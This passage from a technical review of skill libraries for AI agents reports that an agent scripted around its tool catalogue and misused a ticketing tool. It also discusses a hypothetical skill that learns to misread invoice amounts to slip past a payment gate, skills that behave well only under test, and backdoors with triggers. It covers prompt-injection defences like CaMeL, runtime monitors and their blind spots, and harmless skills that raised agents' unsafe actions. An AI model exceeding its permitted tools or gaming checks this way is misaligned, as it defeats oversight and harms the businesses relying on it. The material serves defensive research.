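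One agent could act only through a catalogue of fixed tools, such as "create incident". The catalogue was a closed library, but its tools were off-the-shelf, had no contracts, and had not been vetted for the study. The other agents used a web browser, a command line, or a single general tool that could send the platform any request. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026.

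| How the agent acts | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of fixed tools | 11.5% | 45.2% | 55.6% | 32.9% | $0.51 |
| Browser | 72.4% | 82.9% | 61.8% | 72.2% | $3.29 |
| Command line | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| One general request tool | 72.6% | 80.8% | 68.1% | 73.5% | $0.15 |

With three other leading models, the agent with a command line also beat the one with fixed tools by 35 to 40 percentage points.

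Much of the gap comes from missing tools. The ServiceNow catalogue had 83 tools but no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 tasks. When asked to order an iPad, the agent found the product but had no tool for placing the order, so it created a support ticket instead. This is a problem for oversight as well as capability, because the agent used a permitted action for the wrong purpose and left someone an unnecessary ticket.

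Coarse tools explain most of the remaining gap. On the 444 tasks that every agent had some means of doing, agents with the fixed tools scored 51.6 per cent and agents with the command line scored 72.7 per cent. A tool for creating an incident might accept only a handful of the dozens of fields the platform accepts, so the agent could not set the others even when a task involved them.

The general request tool closed the gap entirely, but only by bringing back the dilemma about primitive actions. An agent with that tool is formally confined to a library of one skill, yet it can do anything its account allows. The ERPNext catalogue fits the same pattern. It had only seven tools, but they could create, read or update almost any type of record, and its gap to the command line was the smallest of the three.

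The agent could also get around the ServiceNow catalogue. On 12 tasks, it created a script on the platform and ran it there to obtain data that no tool offered. Bechard and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict the agent's account instead of its tools. They suggest an account with limited permissions and a separate program that holds the password and filters requests, similar to the gateway Brooker describes. They did not test this design, and their study included no attacks.

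The study probably overstates how much capability an agent would lose with a well-made library, since nobody had designed these catalogues for these tasks. The ServiceNow tasks fall into only 33 types, and a team that knew them in advance would have included a skill for placing orders. In practice, though, the people who write a library don't have the full list of tasks either.

How actions are presented to an agent can also affect its performance. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave agents identical sets of actions, presented either as named tools or as typed commands. Both libraries were closed, and the same program carried out the actions. One fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, scored 20.1 with tools and 56.7 with commands on household tasks. On shopping tasks it scored 64.4 with tools and 59.5 with commands. A comparison between tools and a command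 line can therefore show a large gap that restriction did not cause. Presentation is unlikely to explain the results of Bechard and colleagues, because their general request was a named tool and did as well as the command line.

More freedom helps an agent only if its model is good enough to choose well among the extra actions. When Bechard and colleagues gave the Sonnet agent both a browser and a command line, it completed 72.1 per cent of the ServiceNow tasks, no more than with either alone. It used the browser for 82 per cent of its calls, even on tasks that the command line handled better. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 completed 83.0 per cent with both, compared with 79.1 per cent with the better of the two alone.

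### The cost of planning in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a prominent example of the code-then-execute pattern, in which the model writes its whole program before it sees any outside data. In most comparisons, the undefended agent has the same tools as CaMeL, so the results show the loss of adaptability from planning before reading any data, rather than the effect of a small library.

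*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent on three benchmarks, averaging the results over three models. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test agents against planted instructions, and AgentDyn's tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. The figures for the third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, measure task success under attack.

| Benchmark | Task success without a defence | Task success with CaMeL | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
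|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 71.5% | 41.0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | 73.3% | 0% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 61.6% | 61.1% | 17.2% | 15.9% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped every attack but lowered task success by 30 percentage points. One of the three models had resisted every attack without CaMeL, so it lost 46 points of task success for no added protection. On AgentDyn, agents using CaMeL completed no tasks. On Agent-SafetyBench, CaMeL barely reduced capability but also prevented very few attacks.

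*EvoSafeHarness* presents a rival defence, so its developers had little reason to tune CaMeL to perform well, and small details of the set-up can matter a great deal. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that an ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output when it arrives, but CaMeL has to write code for that output before seeing it. In that paper's tests, CaMeL gave reasonable results only once it had a full description of each tool's output format. The paper describes adding these descriptions as a modest, one-time job. A vetted library should supply them anyway, since each skill declares its type of output.

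Better documentation can't help when the next step depends on what the agent reads. A program can include branches for the cases its author foresaw, but not for an email that asks for something new. *ClawGuard* (2026), which presents a competing defence, describes CaMeL as incompatible with open-ended agents that choose their tool calls as they work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences can't support tasks of this kind. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that defences built on GPT-4o, an older model, mostly kept task success above 50 per cent on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn their task success was far below that of the undefended agent.

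Planning ahead also takes more computation. In Foerster and colleagues' version for agents that operate a computer by screen and mouse, the planned agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the undefended one. Adding a layer of checks on what appeared on the screen raised this to 6.57 times.

The invoice agent avoids most of this loss because it chooses each skill after seeing the result of the previous one. It would still lose some capability, as Zhou and colleagues' agents did when their policies were on, because policies also block some legitimate work.

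### Robots without the right skill

A skill library can limit which places a robot can reach. The planner in *Harness VLA* (2026) can control a robot only by calling the named skills in its library. Some of these skills are simple programmed movements, and another runs a trained network that turns camera images and instructions into motion. The skills for an arm fixed to a table were not enough for tasks that spanned a whole kitchen, so the developers added two that move the robot's base. Without them, no plan could have let the arm reach a cupboard on the far wall.

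A skill can also fail to adapt to a new object or robot. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot may recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it, and that one arm may be unable to make a movement that another can. A `pick_up` skill that reviewers approved for mugs may therefore fail with wine glasses, even though its name could cover both. If its precondition limits it to mugs, the gate blocks the attempt and the robot has no skill for wine glasses. A looser precondition would allow the attempt, but the robot might break the glass.

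To measure how much coarse skills reduce capability, researchers have to separate their effect from that of perception errors. *CaP-X* (2026) makes this possible by having language models write robot programs with either human-designed high-level skills or the low-level functions beneath them. Some tests with the high-level skills make the program rely on cameras, while others give it the true positions of objects, so poor vision can't explain failures in the latter.

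### When a library improves performance

The linear loss matters most in the long run. With little data or time, an agent may do better with a good library than without one, because it has less to learn. Suppose that over T steps, an agent with primitive actions loses 20√T while it learns, and an agent with a library loses 5√T while it learns plus 0.1T from the restriction. The agent with the library has the smaller total loss until T reaches 22,500, after which its total loss is larger.

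| Steps | Loss with primitive actions | Loss with the library |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 22,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 250,000 | 10,000 | 27,500 |

The library is better for the first 22,500 steps and worse after that. The square roots are realistic, because the limits Fruit and Lazaric proved on learning losses grow at roughly this rate, but the other numbers are invented. If the library contains the best behaviour, the restriction does not reduce the agent's performance, and the agent can keep its advantage indefinitely.

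Fruit and Lazaric tested this on their grid with an agent that could act only through the flexible options. As they made the options longer, the agent's regret fell below that of an agent with primitive actions. When they made the options longer still, its regret rose again and eventually exceeded the other agent's. The benefit was more dramatic for Parr and Russell's maze robot, which learned many times faster with its machines than without them.

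Abel's experiments gave mixed results. The agents kept their primitive actions, so their library was open. In a large maze, agents that built options as they explored began to find the goal after about 25 attempts, while an agent with only primitive actions never found it in 100. But in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, two kinds of option that Abel had computed beforehand slowed learning. An algorithm designed to help the agent explore produced all of these options, and nobody had vetted them.

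Ready-made skills reduce what a language model has to work out for itself. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents with an open library, meaning they could call ready-made tools but could also operate the computer by mouse and keyboard. For most models, adding the tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps. Because the agents could ignore a tool that didn't fit, these results show the benefit of good skills but not the capability lost when an agent is restricted to them.

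Fixed tools may help weaker models more than stronger ones. Bechard and colleagues repeated their comparison with two smaller models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model. With Qwen-3.6-27B, success fell by 5 percentage points with fixed tools and by 23 with the command line. With Gemma-4-31B, it fell by 14 and 31 points. However, the agents with fixed tools started from a lower success rate, and as a share of the original rate the Gemma falls were similar, at 37 and 41 per cent. Agents with the command line also still succeeded much more often with both smaller models, so any advantage of fixed tools for weaker models was too small to make up for the gaps in these catalogues.

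### Which jobs suit a closed library

A closed library best suits work that is repetitive and bounded, and in which errors do serious damage. Repetition lets designers learn which skills the work needs and reuse each vetted skill often enough to justify the effort of vetting it. If the work is bounded, they can expect the list of skills to stop growing. The damage that errors would do makes it worthwhile to give up some capability.

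Paying invoices meets all three conditions. Suppose that out of 10,000 invoices, an agent with a closed library refers 1,000 more to employees than an agent with a command line would, and each referral costs €10. The library then adds €10,000 in labor costs and pays for itself if it prevents three wrong payments of €4,000 each. Pharmacy stock control and routine account changes at a bank are probably similar. For a customer-service assistant that only has to send people to the right page, even the very restrictive action-selector pattern may be enough.

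Research is a poor fit for a vetted skill library because each result affects what to do next, so nobody can write all the skills beforehand. In open-ended software work, the agent has to write and run new programs, and a skill that runs any program removes most of the restriction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match their six security patterns to ten kinds of application. For a software engineering agent, they recommend only the pattern that keeps untrusted text away from the model that has the tools. They acknowledge that their patterns stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

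Errors in software are also often easier to correct. If tests catch a mistake before release, the developer can return to the previous version, but a transfer to a fraudster can seldom be reversed. Software errors are harder to correct when the agent can release software or delete customers' data.

Designers can apply the restriction to only part of such a job. A research agent could run any code in an isolated environment with no network connection, and would need a closed library only to order materials or send results to people outside. It would keep most of its freedom to investigate, but the guarantee would cover only the orders and messages, and a wrong result could still go out through a correctly vetted skill.

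## How learned sub-skills make behaviour opaque again

Reviewers can vet a skill and still not know how it works, because many useful skills contain a learned part. Nobody can write explicit rules for grasping a cup from any angle, or for finding the total on an invoice with an unfamiliar layout. Designers instead train a neural network to do it, from examples or by trial and error, and the skill calls this network as a *sub-skill* while it runs. In SayCan, for example, all of the robot's skills were neural networks.

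For the invoice agent, `read_invoice` might be twenty lines of code that open the file, pass the image to a network and return the supplier, amount and due date. Reviewers can read those lines, and the trace shows one call with a sensible name, but nearly all the processing happens inside the network. The network multiplies the pixels by large tables of numbers, called weights, in layer after layer. Most of the weights play some part in reading every document, so nobody can point to the weight that handles discounts the way they could point to a line of ordinary code.

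### What happens to the contract

When a network replaces the hand-written code in `read_invoice`, the contract can keep its wording, but reviewers now have to rely on tests to approve the skill, as they did for the network version of `match_to_order`. The guarantee that the three fields match the document becomes a statistical claim about invoices similar to those the reviewers tested, such as a set of 3,000. If a supplier starts printing the pre-discount price in larger type than the discounted price, the claim no longer covers that supplier's invoices, even though the skill's name, contract and code haven't changed.

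Errors also reach skills with no learned components, because the gate cannot correct a wrong reading or a wrong match. If the network reads €1,420 as €7,420, the gate for `schedule_payment` compares €7,420 with €7,420 and the check passes. The payment stops only if the order's unpaid balance, which comes from a different source, is too small.

How much reviewers can still read depends on how the designers trained the skill.

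### Skills trained toward named goals

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained skills to reach goals that people can name. Their system, h-DQN, played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer must fetch a key to open a door. An upper network picks an object on the screen, such as the key, a ladder or a door. A lower network then moves the explorer until he reaches the object or dies. A separate component, the critic, checks whether he reached it and, if so, rewards the lower network. The upper network's reward is the game's own points, 100 for the key and 300 for the door. A standard network without goals scored 0, while h-DQN reached about 400 points per attempt.

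This is the closest that a learned skill gets to a contract. Reviewers have a list of goals and a test for each, and the trace could read "ladder, reached; key, reached; door, reached". But each test covers only the result, so it doesn't rule out side effects along the way. Making the goals readable also took human work. The researchers built a custom object detector to find the keys and ladders, and the critic's output can only be as accurate as the detector.

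All the goals share one lower network, which takes the goal as an input. Kulkarni and colleagues chose this design so that learning about one goal could help with others. But it makes vetting harder, because further training on the door goal can change how the explorer climbs the ladder, even after reviewers have approved that skill.

The upper network could act only by choosing goals, so it was formally limited to a closed library of skills. However, nobody had vetted those skills, and the lower network could make any move the game allows, so the restriction ruled out very little behaviour. The same is true of option-critic and related methods.

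### Skills learned end to end

In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016), designers specify only the number of options. The agent uses the reward for the whole task to learn what each option does, when it stops and which one to pick. Every option can start in every state, so the options have no preconditions for a reviewer to read.

Learned options are sometimes readable anyway. In a grid of four rooms, the options tended to stop near doorways. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included moving up and the other for sequences that included moving down. But people worked out these descriptions by watching the trained agent, and further training could make them wrong because nothing in the training process preserves them.

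Options also tend to collapse, and the rule for learning when to stop explains why. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing option o in state s, and V(s) the value of choosing again. Training depends on the difference

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Training makes an option less likely to stop in states where A is positive and more likely to stop where A is negative. When the controller always picks the best option, V(s) is the largest of the Q values, so A is never positive and training never makes any option last longer. For example, if three options are worth 5.0, 4.9 and 4.7, A is 0 for the first, which doesn't change, and −0.1 for the second, which becomes more likely to stop.

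Bacon and colleagues noticed that their options became shorter over time. They expected this, since primitive actions are enough to solve any such task. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect in Atari games. The probability of ending an option at each step soon rose to 100 per cent, so every option lasted a single step.

To remedy this, they penalised the agent by η for each switch, which replaces A with A + η in the stopping rule. With η at 0.2 in the example, A + η is +0.1 for the option worth 4.9, which continues, and −0.1 for the one worth 4.7, which tends to stop. In Amidar, a game played on a network of paths, the options then lasted for long stretches and stopped mainly at junctions, where a person would also make a decision. But the results were sensitive to the penalty. In the game Hero, the final score was 2,625 without a penalty and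 anywhere from 0 to 20,100 with one, depending on its size and on how the researchers discounted future penalties. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) learns a separate penalty for each state and option.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) also describes the opposite kind of collapse, in which one option may never end and grow to cover the entire task. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), this happens because only the best current option in a state gets updated, so an option with an early lead keeps improving while the others go unused. Too high a switching cost would have a similar effect, since A + η would then always be positive.

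Both kinds of collapse make the trace uninformative. If every option lasts one step, 600 primitive actions produce 600 lines such as "option 3" or "option 1", and these labels add no information beyond the actions themselves. If one option does everything, the trace is a single line and the gate checks a single call, while every decision that matters happens inside the network.

A good score doesn't show that the options are distinct skills. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, trained option-critic agents on the four-room grid and calculated the average number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000. Some agents learned when to stop an option, while others had to choose a new one after every step, so none of their options could last longer than one step.

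| Number of options | Learned stopping | Forced stop after every step | Forced stop, with random exploration inside options during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Extra options helped almost as much when each could last only one step. Liu and Jing traced the benefit to a fault in learning. In about 60 per cent of states, a typical option had locked onto a wrong action that looked good by chance early in training. Adding options didn't repair any of them, but it cut the chance that all were wrong in the same state from 59 to 4 per cent. A little random exploration during training fixed the fault, and one option then did better than eight had done without it. Someone reviewing the original eight-option agent might have looked for eight different skills, when the agent had eight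 unreliable attempts at the same one. The clearest results come from this small grid. In two versions with neural networks, the effect of learned stopping had no consistent direction.

*The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trains the stopping rule to make an option's end state predictable, using an objective separate from the reward. This kept the options from converging on the same behaviour. The approach is also more promising for oversight, because reviewers can write a contract for an option that ends in a predictable state.

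Adding levels can make skills harder to name. In *Learning Abstract Options*, Riemer, Liu and Tesauro (2018) extended option-critic so that high-level options choose among low-level ones, again without subgoals. They trained agents on 21 Atari games at once. The three-level agent averaged a reward of 13.1 per attempt, compared with 10.6 for ordinary option-critic and 8.4 for an agent without options. Depending on the game, its high-level options lasted 3.2 to 9.7 steps on average, and its low-level options 1.5 to 7.8.

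Riemer and colleagues identify the options only by number. In the two-level agent, a single game accounted on average for 40.9 per cent of a popular option's use, compared with 14.7 per cent in the better-performing three-level agent. The three-level agent used its most common low-level option in both Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game, and Space Invaders, a shooting game. Reusing a skill this way is efficient, but it is hard to think of a name that would tell a supervisor what the skill does in both games.

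### Skills discovered without labels

*Diversity is All You Need* (2018) removes even the task reward. The agent draws a number, z, and acts on it for a whole attempt. A second network, the discriminator, guesses z from the states that the agent visits. The agent earns more when the guess is good, by a reward of the form

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true number and p is the probability of drawing it. With 16 equally likely skills, a perfect discriminator gives a reward of log 16, about 2.77, while one that ignores the agent's behaviour gives 0. The agent therefore learns 16 behaviours that a network can tell apart, whether or not a person would find any of them useful.

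Reviewers receive a set of numbered behaviours. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) notes that such skills often differ only in direction, speed or the position reached, because higher-level descriptions are hard to extract without supervision. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang (2025) gives the example of a simulated cheetah robot that learned to roll in every direction when its designers would have preferred it to run. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) write in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* that the skills are frequently unsafe or impractical in complex environments.

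Researchers have tried to bring human judgement back in. Hussonnois and colleagues add human feedback to training, and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) has people label behaviours with words such as "running" or "jumping". Yang instead uses a foundation model, a large network trained on general data, to score how desirable each state is. This stopped the robot from rolling and flipping. A label like "running" is far more helpful than "skill 7", but it describes only the samples that someone watched. Scoring with a foundation model takes less human effort, but it relies on one opaque network to evaluate another.

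### Skills written as text

Reviewers can read every word of a skill written as instructions for a language model. But the model that follows the instructions is itself a learned component, and a harmless text can change what it will do.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured this in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026). They gave five fairly small language models ordinary, well-meant skills for three benchmarks covering simulated household tasks, online services and similar tools, and general computer use. Each agent worked on harmless requests and related harmful ones, with and without up to three relevant skills in its prompt. In one example, someone asks the agent to microwave a mobile phone. Without a skill, the agent recognises the danger and refuses. With a skill that gives general instructions for such tasks, it still recognises the danger but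 puts the phone in the microwave and switches it on.

On average, the skills raised success on harmless requests by 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action by 10.3 points, from about 43 to 53 per cent. Most of these skills came from records of the agents' own successful work, but expert-written skills had a similar effect, raising success by 8.7 points and the share of harmful requests with an unsafe action by 12.7 points.

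Longer prompts don't explain the increase. The rate of unsafe actions was 43.4 per cent with random skills from the same collection, about the same as with no skills, and 39.1 per cent with unrelated text of equal length. In tests with one model, removing the step-by-step procedure from each skill lowered the rate by 8 to 19 percentage points. The skills seem to do harm for the same reason they are useful, because they tell the agent how to carry out the job at hand. When a language model edited the skills over 100 rounds to improve results on harmless tasks, success rose by a further 9.6 points and unsafe actions by 4.9.

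A reviewer who read the household skill would have found nothing to object to. The text doesn't mention phones, and its effect on the model's willingness to act appears only when someone makes a harmful request. Tests of the skill on harmless requests would have shown an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a separate checker that compared each proposed action with the request and ended the run if the action seemed unsafe. The reported figures match those for one model, Qwen3-30B.

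| Benchmark | Unsafe, no skills | Unsafe, with skills | Unsafe, skills and checker | Harmless tasks completed, with skills | Harmless tasks completed, skills and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 71.3% | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Online services and tools | 22.8% | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Computer use | 53.8% | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

The checker cut unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 points and useful work by 2.7 to 7.7 points. With the checker in place, adding skills raised unsafe actions by at most 5.3 points. Much of the remaining risk therefore comes from the model and the checker rather than the skills.

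All the agents had the same tools with and without skills, so removing a skill took away advice but left every action available. The result therefore concerns guidance in an open library, not confinement to a closed one. In a closed library, an agent without a skill for heating things couldn't have switched on the microwave. The study is still relevant to closed libraries in which a language model carries out written instructions inside a skill. Such a skill can pass its tests on ordinary requests and still make the model more willing to carry out a harmful one.

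### Whether a skill can hide a goal

Tests can't distinguish between two rules that give the same answers on every tested input. A network that reads the total on an invoice and one that reads the largest number near the bottom may give the same answers on all 3,000 test invoices. The second network has merely learned the wrong rule. Describing a skill as having a goal becomes more reasonable when its errors consistently serve a purpose other than the skill's intended one.

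The choice of reward can produce such errors. In option-critic, the reward for the whole task shapes every option, whereas a skill trained toward a subgoal is rewarded only for reaching it. Suppose the company trains `read_invoice` end to end and rewards the agent for each completed payment. An invoice for €12,000 exceeds the payment limit, so the agent gets no reward. If the network misreads it as €9,999, the gate accepts the payment and the agent receives a point. Training would then favour low readings for invoices just above the limit. Trial and error can produce this bias even if the network gets no information about the limit other than the reward.

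This example is hypothetical, but Andre and Russell's mail robot learned to misuse its navigation routine for the same reason. The lesson is to train each skill only on its own result, here the correct amount as a person reads it, and to freeze its weights before training the controller.

A more serious possibility is a skill that behaves well when reviewers test it and pursues a different aim when they don't. It would need to tell tests from real work, hold an aim that extends beyond the current call, and have enough influence to advance that aim. A large language model with a memory and free-text output is a more plausible candidate than a small network that receives one image and returns three fields, which probably can't do this. None of the option-learning experiments demonstrates such a skill, so the concern is theoretical for learned sub-skills.

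Backdoors are a more immediate problem. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone plants on purpose and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd mark in the corner of an invoice. Zhang and colleagues cite *SkillTrojan*, a 2026 study of backdoors in skill implementations. If one ordinary invoice in a million contains the trigger, a test on 3,000 random invoices has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, but the attacker can send an invoice with the trigger at any time.

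### What the remedies restore

One response is to train skills to avoid risky situations. In *Safe Option-Critic*, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) did this by penalising surprise. Their agents maximise

Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ × E[δ²]

where s₀ and o₀ are the starting state and option, δ is the error in the agent's prediction of value, and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it in the four-room grid with a slippery patch, where rewards varied at random between −15 and 15 but averaged the same as elsewhere. An ordinary option-critic agent took the shortest route, through the patch. With the penalty, the agent visited the patch less often, and its total reward varied less.

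With the best setting for each game, the penalty also raised Atari scores from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 761 to 925 in Amidar and from 16,881 to 17,642 in Q*bert. The Q*bert gain is small compared with the variation between games. Too strong a penalty made the agents overcautious, and at ψ = 0.25 the Q*bert score fell to 298.

This restores some predictability, but Jain and colleagues define safety as the absence of surprise, and reliable harm isn't surprising. A payment skill that sent money to a fraudster every time would eventually incur no penalty. Reviewers also have nothing more to read than before, because the options are still unnamed networks that can start in any state.

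Another response is to monitor the skill while it runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes Sentinel, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. The robot's network repeatedly predicts a short series of future movements, and each series overlaps with the one before. Sentinel compares the overlapping parts and raises an alarm if they differ too much, which is a sign of erratic behaviour. A second check uses a model that takes in images and text to judge whether the robot is making progress on the task. The tests included a real robot pushing a chair under a table.

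A monitor like this gives people a chance to step in before a failure is complete, even when nobody understands the skill. It is weakest against a skill that consistently does the wrong thing, because the predictions then agree. For `read_invoice`, a similar monitor could compare the amounts read from two slightly different scans of each invoice and send the invoice to an employee if they differ. It would catch a smudged digit but not a network that always picks the price before discount.

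The same work traces a robot's successes and failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them most, so engineers can remove bad demonstrations or add better ones. Tracing partly explains the robot's behaviour, but engineers still don't know what rule the network learned from the demonstrations.

Narrow inputs and outputs limit the harm a skill can do without making it any easier to understand. Suppose the network in `read_invoice` can return only one of 500 known suppliers, an amount up to €100,000 in whole cents and a due date within 120 days. It then has about 6 × 10¹¹ possible answers, or 39 bits of information. It could still report a wrong amount, but it couldn't pass on a paragraph of instructions that someone planted in the invoice. If the network also starts afresh for each document, it can't carry a plan from one call to the next. The surrounding code enforces both limits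 whatever the network has learned, and reviewers can verify them by reading that code. Even if the skill has a backdoor, triggering it can produce only one of the permitted answers.

Narrow inputs and outputs can't undo a bad reward, however, since the false reading of €9,999 is also a permitted answer.

The most direct response is to study the network itself. A library should make this easier, because a network that only reads invoices can be much smaller than a general language model, and reviewers know what it is for. But even a small network can be hard to interpret. The network that Bacon and colleagues used for Atari games has about 1.7 million weights, calculated from the dimensions they give. Its eight options share nearly all of these weights. Each option has only around 10,000 of its own, in the final layer, so there is no separate component to examine for each one. When Bacon and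 colleagues and Harb and colleagues describe their options as interpretable, they mean that people could recognise a pattern in when the agent used them, not that anyone had found the pattern by studying the weights.

Giving each skill its own network would let reviewers test, freeze and study it separately. They could also change its input to see what its output depends on. For example, they could blank out the totals on a set of invoices and run `read_invoice` again. If the network still returns the same amounts, it is getting them from somewhere else, perhaps the line items or a typical price for that supplier. This would reveal a fault that ordinary accuracy tests miss, but only if a reviewer thinks to look for it.

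## When agents write new skills for the library

A company can vet every skill in its library and still have work that the library doesn't cover. The invoice agent in the earlier example met 20 such one-off problems a day, and each referral cost €10, so the company was under constant pressure to add skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on libraries that change over time, 103 of them from 2026. Li argues that fixed libraries fail partly for an economic reason, which is that people have to write each skill before they know whether it will be useful. The obvious remedy is to let the agent write the missing skills.

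### The skill-writing loop

The best-known early example is Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that worked in a loop to play the video game Minecraft.

1. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task a little beyond what the agent has already done, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, with the five most relevant programs from the library in its prompt.
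3. The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 revises it in response to errors, for up to four rounds.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded.
5. If it did, the system stores the program under a short description. Later searches compare these descriptions with the new task.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. In a new world, it completed each of four unfamiliar tasks in an average of 18 to 21 rounds with its library and 26 to 36 without it.

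No human reviewed the programs. The judge in step 4 decided which ones entered the library, and without it the agent found 73 per cent fewer items. The judge sometimes rejected good programs, for example when it failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. The opposite mistake would let in a bad program, which Voyager could then use to build new ones. The judge also checked only whether the task had succeeded, so a program that crafted the shovel but destroyed a house in the process could have passed. The library was open-ended, since GPT-4 could write any program that the game's control functions allowed.

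A more recent system, described by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Skill1*, trains one fairly small model to carry out the whole loop. The model searches the library, ranks the results and attempts the task with the top-ranked skill in its prompt. It then writes a new skill, consisting of a strategy and a description of when to use it. The system stores this skill only if the task succeeded. Each stored skill s has a utility score, which changes after every task for which the search retrieved it:

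U(s) ← (1 − α) U(s) + α r

Here r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α sets how quickly older results lose weight. The reward for writing a new skill is r minus the highest utility among the retrieved skills. A success earns 0.1 if the best retrieved skill has a utility of 0.9, and 0.7 if that utility is 0.3. The model therefore gets the most reward for writing successful skills where the library is weak.

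On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Skill1 succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for the best agent trained without skills. Skill1's library was also open, because the skills were advice and the agent could take any action in the simulation.

The loop can't start in a closed library. An agent that can act only through six skills can't attempt to record a credit note, so it has no successful steps to store. The company could let the agent practise with general tools in a test copy of the ledger and the bank, then have people review any new skills before adding them to the real library. The real library would stay closed, but the agent could practise only on situations that the copy reproduces.

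Alternatively, the agent could build a new skill entirely from calls to existing ones, like the macro actions of 1972. If every inner call still passes through the gate, and the new skill has no other access, it can't do anything that the controller couldn't already do, so the worst-case risk V stays the same. Reviewers mainly have to check that the skill's name and contract describe it correctly. The agent can't build a skill for credit notes this way, because they require a kind of ledger entry that no existing skill can make.

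### Whether people still need to write skills

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, compared skills written by people with skills that agents wrote for themselves. Its 87 tasks range from natural science to office work, and a program checks each result. The agents worked from a command line, so the library was open. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The researchers also tested self-written skills with three of these combinations.

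| Agent | No skills | Human-written skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

Jiang and colleagues report that in the first release, human-written skills raised scores by 16.2 points and self-written ones lowered them by 1.3. The tasks and models have changed since then, so the larger loss reported later doesn't mean that agents have become worse at writing skills.

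The test also left out half of Voyager's loop, because the session that wrote the skills was told not to solve the task and so had no successful attempt to learn from. A fresh session then used the skills. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI and found that in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills it had been given. The contents of unopened skills can't explain a drop of 11 points, so the result is weak evidence about how good the skills were.

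In another case, an agent wrote itself a skill that wrongly gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres. In two runs, the agent relied on the skill's script and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Even this example is not clear-cut, because the benchmark's test was later changed to accept millimetres as well.

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found a similar pattern in investment management. Human-written skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, though part of that gain came from tested calculation programs in the skill packages, which the agents otherwise lacked. Self-written skills raised the score only to 0.371, a gain that could be due to chance, and agents used 64 per cent more tokens than when working without skills. The agents again had to write their skills before answering. The library was open, meaning agents could answer without using a skill.

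By October 2026, an automatic optimizer had outperformed the human authors. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent test a draft skill, study the failures and write up to four revised versions. The agent's instructions for this process were themselves a skill, which the system had improved by the same method. The results below are for 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna, again with an open library.

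| Source of the skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skills | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without practice | 42.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ with its improved instructions | 60.7% |

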